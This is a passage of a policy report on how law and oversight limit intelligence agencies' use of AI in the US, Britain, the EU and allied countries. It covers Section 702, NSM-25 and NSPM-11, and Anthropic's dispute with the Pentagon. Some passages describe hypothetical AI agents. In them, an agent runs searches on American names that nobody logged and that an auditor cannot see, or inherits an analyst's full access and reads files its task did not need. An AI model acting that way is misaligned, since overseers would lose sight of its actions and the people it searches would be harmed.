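The second argument is that Claude is not reliable enough to select and attack targets by itself. Anthropic knows the model's failures better than any customer does, and a mistake may kill somebody. The Pentagon can reply that it tests its own weapons, and that Claude should be compared with soldiers, who also make mistakes. For decades it has used defensive guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. But those guns do one narrow job, and a general-purpose model can fail in ways that are harder to anticipate.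 Neither side has published test results that would settle the question.

The reliability argument justifies a restriction only until the model improves, so it makes sense for the company and the government to test the model together against a standard agreed in advance. The surveillance argument would hold even if Claude never made a mistake. Only legislation would bind the government whichever model it used, so a supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard. But a refusal hardly hinders the government while other models are available, and it is reasonable for a company to insist on it until Congress acts.

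## What limits US agencies' own use of AI?

An intelligence agency must obey the same surveillance laws whether it analyses data with a frontier model or a spreadsheet. These laws matter more than a supplier's terms, which cover only that supplier's models. President Biden added rules specifically for AI in October 2024, and President Trump withdrew them in June 2026. The government does not appear to have published a replacement.

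### Laws that apply to any tool

The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires a judge's warrant before the government searches a home, a phone or private messages. It protects people in the United States and Americans abroad, but not foreigners abroad. For decades the Supreme Court held that people lose most of this protection for records they give to a company, such as a bank. It made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company.

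Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after the Senate's Church Committee exposed spying on civil rights leaders and anti-war protesters. The act normally requires an agency to get an order from a special court that meets in secret before wiretapping someone inside the country for intelligence purposes. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, allows agencies to collect foreigners' messages from American companies without an individual order for each target.

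*Executive Order 12333* (1981, since amended) governs most foreign collection that FISA does not cover, such as tapping a cable abroad. It requires agencies to consider the rights of "United States persons", who include citizens, permanent residents and most American organisations. Agencies may collect, keep and share information about them only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. Foreigners get weaker protection from a 2022 White House order on signals intelligence that recognises everyone's legitimate privacy interests in their personal information.

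### Section 702 after its lapse

Each year, the surveillance court approves certifications that set the scope and rules of section 702 collection. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the agencies use section 702 to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, and that the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. That figure measures how often the material appears in the briefing, but doesn't measure how much information the president would lack without it.

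When a foreign target writes to an American, the agency gets both sides of the conversation. Officials can then search the stored messages for a particular American, known as running a query, without a warrant. A court opinion unsealed in 2023 recorded more than 278,000 improper FBI queries, including some on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. A federal appeals court in New York held in 2019 that a query could count as a separate search under the Fourth Amendment. A trial judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI had violated the amendment by searching for one US resident's messages without a warrant, but she still admitted the evidence.

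Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not agreed on a renewal. Collection continued because the law allows it until a certification expires, and the court had approved a new one in March, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains. American companies must therefore keep handing over data until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the DNI, Jay Clayton, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies began to refuse.

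The House passed a renewal in April with monthly reviews of every FBI search for an American's information, approval of those searches by FBI lawyers, and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. The Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up. Reformers want a warrant requirement, and the administration wants a renewal before Democrats take control of Congress in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not settled the matter by mid-November.

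### Cheap analysis of data already held or bought

Most of these rules apply when an agency collects information, searches it for a named American or passes it on. They place fewer limits on using AI to read everything the agency already holds. As Anthropic argued in its dispute with the Pentagon, a shortage of analysts no longer limits how much of that information an agency can examine.

Software can make it unclear when a rule applies, as a dispute over search filters shows. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes an unpublished ruling in which the surveillance court criticised tools that let analysts narrow a broad search to particular people, including Americans, without logging a query. WIRED reported that the administration's deadline for reviewing the ruling for release passed in September. The FBI's director,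 Kash Patel, says more than 99% of the bureau's queries now follow the rules. The FBI counted 5,518 queries about Americans in the year to November 2024, so a 1% error rate at that volume would mean about 55 improper queries. Neither figure would include filter searches that nobody logged as queries.

AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, could make the problem worse. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to summarise a foreign official's business contacts. The agent might run 50 searches, some on American names that the analyst never typed. If the agency records only the original request, an auditor will not see those searches. Recording every search would be fairly easy, but the rules also require a written reason for some of them, and it is unclear whether a reason written by the agent should count.

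Purchased data raises a different problem, because the agency does not have to compel anyone to hand it over. Many phone apps pass on their users' locations, which data brokers then sell. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) describes warrantless government purchases of this data as entirely legal. Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, compared the practice to police paying a landlord to let them into a tenant's flat. Government lawyers have argued that the limits *Carpenter* places on demanding data do not apply to buying it. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided the point.

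Brokers usually replace names with code numbers, but this gives little protection. In a 2013 study of 1.5 million phone users, four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. An analyst could already use ordinary software to find where a phone is kept overnight. A language model also makes it easy to combine that location with property records, social media posts and old reports, then write a profile of the owner. More than two dozen advocacy groups made a similar argument to Congress in November, saying AI had made the need for reform particularly acute, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*.

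Intelligence officials can reply that foreign spies and ordinary companies may buy the same records, so a ban would put only American agencies at a disadvantage. This is a good reason to regulate the brokers too, but not to hold the government to the same rules as an advertiser, which cannot arrest anyone. The House passed a bill in 2024 to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate did not vote on it.

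### Biden's rules for AI

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), published with NSM-25, regulated what agencies did with AI, including analysis of data they already held. It banned agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose of:

- tracking people solely because they exercised rights such as free speech
- unlawfully suppressing speech or access to a lawyer
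- unlawfully disadvantaging people because of their ethnicity, sex, religion or similar characteristics
- inferring someone's emotions from data about them, without a lawful and justified reason
- inferring religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone
- estimating civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- making final immigration decisions
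- issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI without warning the reader
- removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons

Agencies could pursue another group of uses, called "high-impact", only with safeguards. These included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or security threat when this could affect their safety, liberty or job. They also included tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, and producing finished intelligence analysis solely with AI.

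Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to write down the system's purpose, expected benefits, possible failures and data sources. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use it. Staff also had to test the system in realistic conditions, look for harmful bias, train its operators and make named people accountable for decisions. Where feasible, someone outside the development team had to review it. Agencies then had to monitor the system and include it in a yearly inventory sent to the president's national security adviser.

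An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the safeguard would seriously impede critical operations or make people less safe. The officer had to tell the agency's leaders immediately and the national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon and the DNI had to publish the number of waivers each year, but not the reasons for them.

The framework also directed departments to write rules for models trained on information that later proved inaccurate or improperly obtained. Existing surveillance rules often require an agency to delete such information, but deleting a file does not remove its effect on a model trained on it.

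Biden's rules had significant loopholes. An agency that tracked someone because of a protest and a suspicious flight could say it had not acted "solely" on the protest, and several bans covered only conduct that was already unlawful. Like both memoranda, the framework gave nobody a right to sue. Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following the safeguards. That was three months into Trump's term, and it is not publicly known how many agencies met the deadline.

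### What NSPM-11 put in their place

Trump rescinded NSM-25 along with guidance that almost certainly includes the framework, which the Biden White House had issued to carry out part of that memorandum. Section 2(d) of NSPM-11, which is much shorter than the framework, forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The White House made commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

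| | 2024 framework | Public text of NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Nine specific uses | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Before use | Weigh benefits against risks to people, test, seek independent review where practicable | Test security and performance |
| Records | Yearly inventory of high-impact uses | Left to a later policy |
| Public reporting | Number of waivers, with oversight reports as far as secrecy allows | None specified |
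| Main officials responsible | Chief AI officers, governance boards, civil liberties officers | Commanders and agency heads |

EPIC, a privacy group, objected that section 2(d) refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although permanent residents and other noncitizens also have constitutional rights. A presidential memorandum cannot take those rights away, but if an agency copied the wording into its instructions for staff, they might check only whether a person was a citizen.

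NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new policy on the use of AI in national security systems. The classified annex was due by the same date. The government does not appear to have announced either by early December, but it could have issued the annex without telling the public, and the policy may also be in restricted circulation. Agencies must update their own guidance once the new policy appears, so some may still be using procedures they wrote under Biden.

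The new policy may restore some of what Trump removed. NSPM-11 tells the policy's drafters, the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, to stay as close as appropriate to the rules for civilian agencies. Those rules require risk management for high-impact AI and a chief AI officer in each agency, according to AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) treats the committee as part of cyber security governance and gives the director of the NSA a leading role in cyber security. Expertise in that field is useful for keeping hackers out of a model, but less useful for deciding whose records an analyst should examine.

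The Senate Intelligence Committee recently encouraged agencies to evaluate tools that assess risk from a person's voice when vetting staff, contractors and informants. The framework's ban on inferring emotions would have covered a tool that worked by detecting stress, unless the agency had a lawful and justified reason. For decisions about employees, the agency would also have had to follow rules on notice and appeals. The public text of NSPM-11 contains no similar rules.

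### Finding smugglers in purchased location data

Suppose an intelligence agency buys 90 days of location records from phones in a foreign port city and asks a model to find people whose pattern of life (their routine, including where they sleep, work and meet others) resembles that of a known arms smuggler. The data covers 300,000 phones, with one record per phone every 15 minutes, or about 2.6 billion records. About 6,000 of the phones belong to Americans. If the model flags 0.5% of all phones, and flags Americans' phones at the same rate as the rest, it will flag 1,500 phones, including about 30 that belong to Americans.

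The general surveillance laws would probably not stop the agency. Section 702 does not apply, because nobody compelled a company to hand over the records, and government lawyers do not regard the purchase as a search. Under Executive Order 12333, the agency would need a valid intelligence purpose and have to follow its procedures for Americans' data. The Pentagon's procedures count information that anyone can buy as publicly available, which makes it easier to collect.

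The DNI's office issued a separate framework on purchased data in May 2024, which called for extra safeguards for sensitive records. Trump's rescission probably left it in place, because it covers data rather than AI. An agency can also set stricter limits itself. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it kept location records from phones inside the United States in a separate database, and that it had approved searches of that database only five times in two and a half years.

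Under the 2024 AI framework, the required safeguards would have depended on what the agency did with the 1,500 names. If it used the model only to find busy smuggling routes, the safeguards might not have applied. If it used the model to label people as threats and then watch or detain them, the use would have been high-impact, and the agency would have had to test the model on realistic data, check whether it wrongly flagged fishermen or night-shift workers, and decide whether the expected benefit justified the risk. If a suspected ship was leaving the next day, the chief AI officer could have waived the tests and reported the waiver.

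Under NSPM-11, the agency must still test whether the model works, and its director remains accountable. But if its lawyers consider the search lawful and authorised, the public text does not require the agency to weigh the risk to the people flagged, decide against using the model, or list this use in an inventory, though a careful director might do all three.

Removing the framework makes less difference for a plainly abusive request, such as finding everyone who attended a protest in Washington. The framework banned tracking people solely for attending a protest, but Section 2(d) requires respect for civil liberties, and the attorney general's procedures already forbid intelligence agencies to collect information on Americans solely to monitor protected speech. The removal therefore matters most for requests that are probably lawful but could harm many innocent people.

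### What Congress has added and what it might add

Parts of the 2026 intelligence act apply regardless of the president's policy. Section 6602 covers how intelligence agencies develop and use AI, and section 6603 covers applying their AI policies to publicly available models. Neither section repeats the framework's list of banned uses.

The Senate's 2027 bill would go further on military targeting. Section 702 of the bill (unrelated to section 702 of FISA) would have the DNI examine how intelligence agencies use AI in choosing targets for lethal attacks and issue policies to reduce the risks. Section 706 would require agencies to label any AI output they use for this purpose. With a label, a commander would know that a building's description came from a model but not how often the model is wrong, so the label would be more useful with a tested error rate.

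Section 703 would require a review of how agencies label other intelligence produced or altered by AI, and of whether their access controls are adequate for AI agents. The DNI would also have to issue a policy on agents. That policy could address unlogged searches if it covers those an agent runs on its own initiative. Otherwise, an agent that inherited an analyst's full access could read files its task did not require.

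Section 705 would require the DNI to report any novel use of AI to the congressional intelligence committees before agencies deploy it. Under the 2024 framework, inventories went to the White House, so this would give Congress earlier information than Biden's rules did. How much agencies had to report would depend on the meaning of "novel". An agency could argue that using a new model to find patterns of life does not count, because the technique is old.

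None of these four sections would ban a use of AI or require a warrant. Other parts of the bill, which do not mention AI, might do more to protect Americans. Section 506 would bar the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting information on US persons, and section 609 would limit the legal definition of intelligence to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence.

### Who can check compliance?

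Inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside their own departments, can see classified records and interview staff. In 2023 Homeland Security's inspector general found that three of the department's agencies had broken privacy rules when they bought and used phone location data. But inspectors general can only recommend changes, and the president can remove them. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the notice required by law. A federal judge later found the removals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

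Courts can order an agency to stop, but they rarely get to rule on secret surveillance because people usually cannot prove it affected them, and so cannot sue. Criminal defendants have a better chance of challenging the surveillance, since prosecutors must disclose when their evidence comes from section 702 collection. The surveillance court reviews section 702 every year, mostly without hearing from anyone the government has watched. It has no general role in data purchases or in collection under Executive Order 12333.

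The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified files and publish what it finds. Its 2023 report recommended that the surveillance court approve queries about Americans. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving only one member. The board needs three for a quorum and does not appear to have regained a quorum since. Even a full board could not oversee all intelligence work, because its legal mandate is limited to counterterrorism.

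The congressional committees have the most power, because they can demand documents, withhold money and change the law. But they may now have less access to information. Crowell & Moring reports that on 20 November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold any communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged. The order would cover AI companies with federal contracts, which may know better than an agency's leaders how its staff use a model.

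AI could also help with oversight. The Senate Intelligence Committee wants the CIA to use it to speed up declassification of the Church Committee's archives. Auditors could use a model to search millions of query logs for suspicious patterns, but only if agencies keep complete logs.

### Was the framework worth keeping?

Defenders of the change point out that the Constitution, FISA and the attorney general's procedures still apply. They can also argue that many of the framework's bans repeated existing law, and that its assessments took time that analysts might not have in a war. The White House complained of "undue bureaucracy" and argued that rivals were adopting AI with little regard for civil liberties.

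Two former officials defend NSPM-11 in more detail, though with reservations, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the memo requires speed and safeguards together. He values its plans for government testing and the clear responsibility it gives commanders. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who sees continuity between the two memoranda, considers human accountability the right approach, but he doubts that people will trust this administration to respect its own written limits.

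EPIC's main complaint is that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect rights without explaining how. Critics can add that accountability after a mistake does little for someone a model has wrongly labelled a threat, especially if that person never finds out. Written assessments are useful partly because they give an investigator something to examine. Locke Step makes the same argument for warrants in an opinion essay, *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. An inspector general could find 17 serious errors and omissions in the wiretap applications on Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, because officials had put their case in writing and sworn to it.

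The critics have the better case on procedure. Biden's bans were narrower than they looked, so losing them matters less than losing the assessments, inventories and public waiver counts. The administration could have simplified these or kept them until the new policy was ready. The defenders are right that safeguards should not delay every routine task, but the framework's strictest requirements applied only to high-impact uses and already allowed waivers.

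Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into statute. Agencies already have to obey the law, so this would achieve little unless Congress also decided what is unlawful. Congress could start by requiring agencies to get a court order before searching for Americans in purchased location data, except in emergencies, and by applying the same rules to an AI agent's searches as to an analyst's.

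## How do Britain, Europe and other allies differ?

If a British intelligence service bought the phone-location records in the smuggling example, it would probably need a minister's warrant and a judge's approval to keep them. US government lawyers say American agencies can buy such data without a warrant. Allied governments tend to publish less than the US government about what their services collect. Most also depend on American companies for the strongest AI models.

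### Few public orders to collect

NSPM-11 openly directs American agencies to prioritise foreign AI. No British, French, Canadian or Australian equivalent appears to be public, so outsiders can judge those countries' priorities only from their general laws. Britain's Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets GCHQ and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, act in the interests of national security or the country's economic well-being, or to fight serious crime. A foreign chipmaker's production plans could fall under the first two. French law lists the country's major economic, industrial and scientific interests among the permitted purposes of surveillance, which is more openly commercial than anything in American policy.

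The EU has no spy service of its own, but a small centre in Brussels analyses the intelligence that member states choose to send it. The Five Eyes countries routinely share intelligence, so Britain, Canada and Australia may learn much of what they know about Chinese AI from the United States. The best-documented allied work on Chinese AI is open testing, such as the assessment of Kimi K3 that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published with CAISI.

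### Testing and protection in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not an intelligence agency, but it has close links to the security services. AISI lists £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. As of June 2026, its interim director was Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, and some of its policy and operations staff had come from the national security community. In a statement published by Parliament, the government said AISI would draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

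Another partner is the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which brings together GCHQ, the NCSC, universities and companies. Brian Sims reported in *Security Matters* that it started with £8.22 million of government money. That is about an eighth of AISI's yearly funding, enough to support research but not to secure a large developer's data centres.

These links help AISI's testers learn what real attackers are doing. They may also make developers wonder who else will see their unreleased models. AISI has no legal power to demand those models, so it depends on developers' trust.

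Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers on security. In November 2023 it and the US agency CISA published guidelines, endorsed by agencies from 18 countries, on protecting AI systems from design to daily operation. The NCSC also tracks how models can help attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski, in a draft that has not been peer-reviewed, cite its finding that within 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it. One full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack, and defenders could detect the models' activity fairly easily.

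Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ, which therefore faces the same conflict as the NSA over whether to disclose software flaws that its spies want to exploit. Under the process GCHQ described in 2018, the head of the NCSC chairs the committee that oversees these decisions. This gives the defensive side more influence than it has in Washington, but outsiders cannot see how often it prevails.

British law gives the government some tools that do not depend on a developer's cooperation. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI. The National Security Act 2023 made it a crime, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, to obtain trade secrets for a foreign power. Prosecutors must still prove the link to a foreign power, and the American espionage case against Linwei Ding failed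 on that point.

### Language models inside British agencies

An unnamed British source said in the Hindustan Times article that by mid-2025 everyone in the British intelligence community had access to a language model for top-secret work. The source said the agencies tried to follow the leading models closely. The agencies reduced invented answers with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches trusted documents and gives the relevant passages to the model. This helps with facts that are in the documents, but the model can still misread them.

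Richard Carter of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, said the agencies wanted reliability more than the AI agents that companies were building. He was concerned that an agent writes its own next instruction, so one mistake can lead to others. In OpenAI's own evaluation, its agent at the time gave invented information in about 8% of answers. If each step had an independent 8% chance of error, an agent would make at least one error in 57% of ten-step tasks. Newer models may do better, but there is no public measurement of error rates on British intelligence work.

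### Bulk datasets and British judges

A bulk personal dataset, such as a travel company's customer records, contains information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the intelligence services. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a service needs a warrant from a senior minister to keep such a dataset, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve the warrant, as Inside Privacy's *Changes to the UK Investigatory Powers Regime Receive Royal Assent* explains. Judicial Commissioners are serving or retired senior judges. The same rules apply if a service buys the data.

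Britain's intelligence services wanted easier access to public material such as news archives, partly to train AI. Anderson (2023), in *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, supported lighter rules for a new category of datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, with a condition on how datasets entered that category. The government argued in its notes to the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* that the old safeguards went beyond what human rights law required for some of this material.

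The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* introduced the lighter rules on 14 October 2024. To decide whether they apply, a service must consider all the circumstances, and in particular:

- the nature of the data
- how far people published it themselves or agreed to its publication
- whether an editor or someone following professional standards controlled its publication
- how widely known it is
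- how much others have already used it in public

The head of the service can then authorise keeping and examining the dataset for 12 months, if they consider this necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner must normally approve the decision, but under the Act the commissioner reviews only whether the dataset belongs in the low-privacy group. The service judges necessity and proportionality itself. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, which means checking that the service's conclusion about the group was lawful and reasonable, without making the decision afresh.

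A service can also ask a commissioner to approve a whole category, such as published news archives. It can then add datasets of that kind without returning to the commissioner each time. In an urgent case, the service can start before it has approval, and the commissioner has three working days to approve or stop it. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee receives regular reports on the categories.

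The five factors suit a news archive better than material from which a model can infer secrets. Suppose a service collects 10 million public social media profiles. The owners posted them, which favours the lighter rules, but a model might infer someone's religion or illness from posts that mention neither. None of the five factors covers what an analysis might reveal, though a commissioner could consider it among "all the circumstances". Because a category can be defined partly by its use, a careful commissioner could approve the profiles only for training a translation tool.

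Since April 2025 a service has also needed a warrant to examine certain datasets held by another organisation. According to the official notes to the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, this applies only when the service has access of a kind that is not generally available, commercially or otherwise. An AI agent could therefore run thousands of searches without this warrant in a database open to any paying customer, as long as the service did not build its own copy from the results.

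Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* criticised the detailed guidance on both sets of rules as ambiguous and open to arbitrary use. The best reason to take this criticism seriously is a January 2023 ruling by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints against the intelligence services. It ruled that MI5, the domestic service, had unlawfully held personal data for years because it lacked proper controls on storage and deletion. Judges had approved warrants without knowing about the problem. However, people can bring a case to the tribunal without first proving that a service watched them, a requirement that is much harder to avoid in an American court.

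### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. Paragraph 3 of the EU AI Act's *Article 2* applies this principle in three parts:

1. The Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law or affect member states' powers over national security, whatever body they entrust with the work.
2. It does not apply to an AI system so far as someone sells, supplies or uses it *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes. This holds for private companies as well as public agencies.
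3. It does not apply to a system that nobody has sold or put into service in the EU if the system's output is used there exclusively for those purposes.

The third part of the EU AI Act's exclusion would cover, for example, a French service that receives results from a system in the United States. *Recital 24* justifies the military part of the exclusion on the grounds that public international law also governs defence.

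The word "exclusively" matters when two bodies use the same product. The AI Act does not limit an intelligence service's use of face recognition to find a foreign spy, but if the police use the same product to find a thief, the Act's rules on biometric identification apply and the supplier has to meet them. The second and third parts also refer to AI *systems* rather than models, so a developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU keeps its duties for that model even if an intelligence service is one of its customers.

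The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the Act's exclusion may be narrower than it looks. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that the national security exception in EU law covered only activities that governments carry out by themselves, so EU law applies when a government makes a private company keep or hand over data. The court based this on the EU's treaties, which rank above the AI Act, so it could read the Act's exclusion narrowly in a future case.

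The court also separated national security from ordinary public security. A threat to national security must be serious and either present or foreseeable, whereas the general risk of crime and disorder is permanent. This distinction is hard to apply to a product because a supplier cannot know in advance which kind of threat its customer will face. Critics fear that governments will label border control as national security. Vogiatzoglou expects commercial pressure to limit the exclusion, since a supplier that also wants to sell to the police would have to build a second version.

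### What still binds European services

The European Convention on Human Rights has no blanket exclusion for national security. It covers 46 countries, including Britain and every EU member. People can take a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg after trying their national courts.

The European Court of Human Rights' main ruling on mass surveillance grew out of the Snowden leaks. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* describes a 2016 review of four British bulk powers: interception, collecting communications data, hacking equipment and keeping personal datasets. In May 2021 the court ruled that bulk interception was not unlawful in itself but needed safeguards throughout. An independent body must authorise it at the start, the service must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, and someone independent must supervise the work and review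 it afterwards.

The European Court of Human Rights found three faults in the British interception system it reviewed. A minister authorised interception without independent approval, warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and search terms linked to a particular person did not need prior internal approval. On the same day, the court faulted Sweden's rules on sharing intercepted material abroad and on reviewing complaints. In 2023 it ruled that people outside Britain could complain about interception carried out inside Britain. The US Fourth Amendment does not give foreigners abroad this protection.

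The Strasbourg court treated the intrusion as growing in stages, from gathering messages to applying search terms and then to an analyst reading the results. A language model can read every message without an analyst choosing any search terms, which merges the last two stages. The court does not appear to have decided whether reading by a machine counts as examination. If machine reading does not count, a service could analyse everybody's messages and apply the strictest safeguards only to the people the model flags. The court also works slowly. The first applicants in the British case complained in 2013, and Parliament had replaced the disputed law by the time they won.

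In 2024 the Council of Europe, which also created the European Convention on Human Rights, opened a convention on AI for signature. Countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. Vogiatzoglou considers this exemption hard to justify, because the human rights convention has none. It makes little practical difference to Europeans, because they can still take complaints to the European Court of Human Rights and the AI convention has no court of its own.

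### Weight security in the EU

The EU does more than the United States to make protecting model weights a legal duty. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure adequate cyber security for the models and the hardware they run on. It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

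A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs it must state which attackers its security should keep out, including at least insiders, and outsiders who do not work for a state. It should record every device that holds the model's weights, restrict access to them, screen staff who could gain access and have outsiders test its defences. A draft from March 2025 had set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final code instead describes the attackers, which sets roughly the same level of security and does not clearly require protection against a leading intelligence service.

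OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, but the duty in the Act still applies to it. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It appears not to have fined any developer over stolen or poorly protected weights. The code's security commitment exempts any model weaker than one anybody can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

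### France

France keeps espionage and protection more clearly separate than Britain or the United States do. Its cyber security agency, ANSSI, answers to the prime minister's office and does not collect intelligence, so it has less reason than the NSA to keep a software flaw secret. In January 2025 the government created a national institute for AI evaluation and security, which coordinates ANSSI and several research bodies.

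French law also has separate rules for automated analysis. Since 2015 it has let the intelligence services run algorithms on phone and internet companies' connection data to look for signs of terrorism. A 2024 law extended this to foreign interference and threats to national defence, as a trial until 2028. The prime minister authorises each algorithm after an opinion from an independent commission, and the service needs a further authorisation to identify the people behind a match. If the prime minister overrides the commission, France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, must rule.

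France's Council of State has also shown that a national court can stretch the European rules. The 2020 judgment that Vogiatzoglou relies on came partly from French cases. When those cases returned to the council in 2021, it still allowed the government to make phone companies keep everybody's traffic data, because it judged the threat to national security to be serious and continuing. It required the government to reassess that threat regularly.

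France has a domestic supplier in Mistral, which a Hindustan Times article describes as a partner of AMIAD, the French military's AI agency. One of Mistral's models is particularly good at Arabic and South Asian languages such as Tamil, which is useful for intelligence work. But having a domestic model supplier has not ended France's dependence on foreign software. Its domestic intelligence service has used software from the American company Palantir since 2016.

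### Canada and Australia

Canada has a strong system of advance approval. Its signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), needs ministerial authorisation to collect foreign intelligence in ways that might otherwise break Canadian law, and the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must approve that authorisation. The domestic security service needs a court's permission to keep datasets that mainly concern Canadians, but a published review by Canada's intelligence watchdog found that the service was not applying the dataset rules as the law intended. CSE's 2025 AI strategy set out aims for adopting AI responsibly and countering hostile uses of it, but no one has published an assessment of how well the agency follows it.

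Australia relies more on ministers. Its signals agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, normally needs a minister's authorisation to gather intelligence on an Australian, but not a judge's approval. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can enter agencies' premises, compel testimony and read secret files, and publishes yearly reports. Little public detail exists on how these powers apply to language models. In 2024 Australia chose Amazon's cloud division to build data centres for its top-secret information, at a cost of at least A$2 billion. The data centres are in Australia but use an American company's technology.

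### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to exceed what industry anticipated and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. The NSA and CISA signed for the United States.

The Decoder, citing the *Guardian*, reported that the agencies expected models that could take down governments within months. The published statement does not contain that claim. It also gives no test results, so readers have to trust the agencies' judgement about the timing.

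Most of the advice would have been sensible without AI: disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install updates faster, replace unsupported software, limit access and practise responding to a break-in. The agencies acknowledged that these steps were not new. They also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence. Anthropic's Fable 5 was still switched off worldwide on the day they published this advice.

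### Dependence on American models

As worded, the June restriction on Anthropic's models at first applied to AISI and the NCSC just as it did to a hostile intelligence service. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. A copy of a model already installed on a British secret network would probably have kept working, but it is not publicly known which models British agencies use.

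The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Alphabet, Google's American parent company, owns London-based DeepMind. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 MW, while Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

**Domestic models** are the most ambitious answer. Britain has given its Sovereign AI Unit £500 million to invest, and a group of British companies planned to release an open-weight national model in late 2026. The EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, partly to pay for four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each. One American site already has about 550,000. The cost of the largest training runs has multiplied by 2 to 3.5 each year, but the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. A determined middle-sized country can therefore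 build something like last year's best model. That would be good enough for translating documents or sorting security alerts, but may be too weak to defend against attackers who use newer models.

**Retained open weights** cost much less. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments store copies of open-weight models and own enough chips to run them, because a hosting service can cut off access just as a developer can. They estimate the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. Under the power assumptions used earlier, 64 chips draw about 116 kW, so Isambard-AI's electricity supply could support roughly 40 groups of that size. Britain therefore has ample resources to run a strong model, though not to train one at the frontier.

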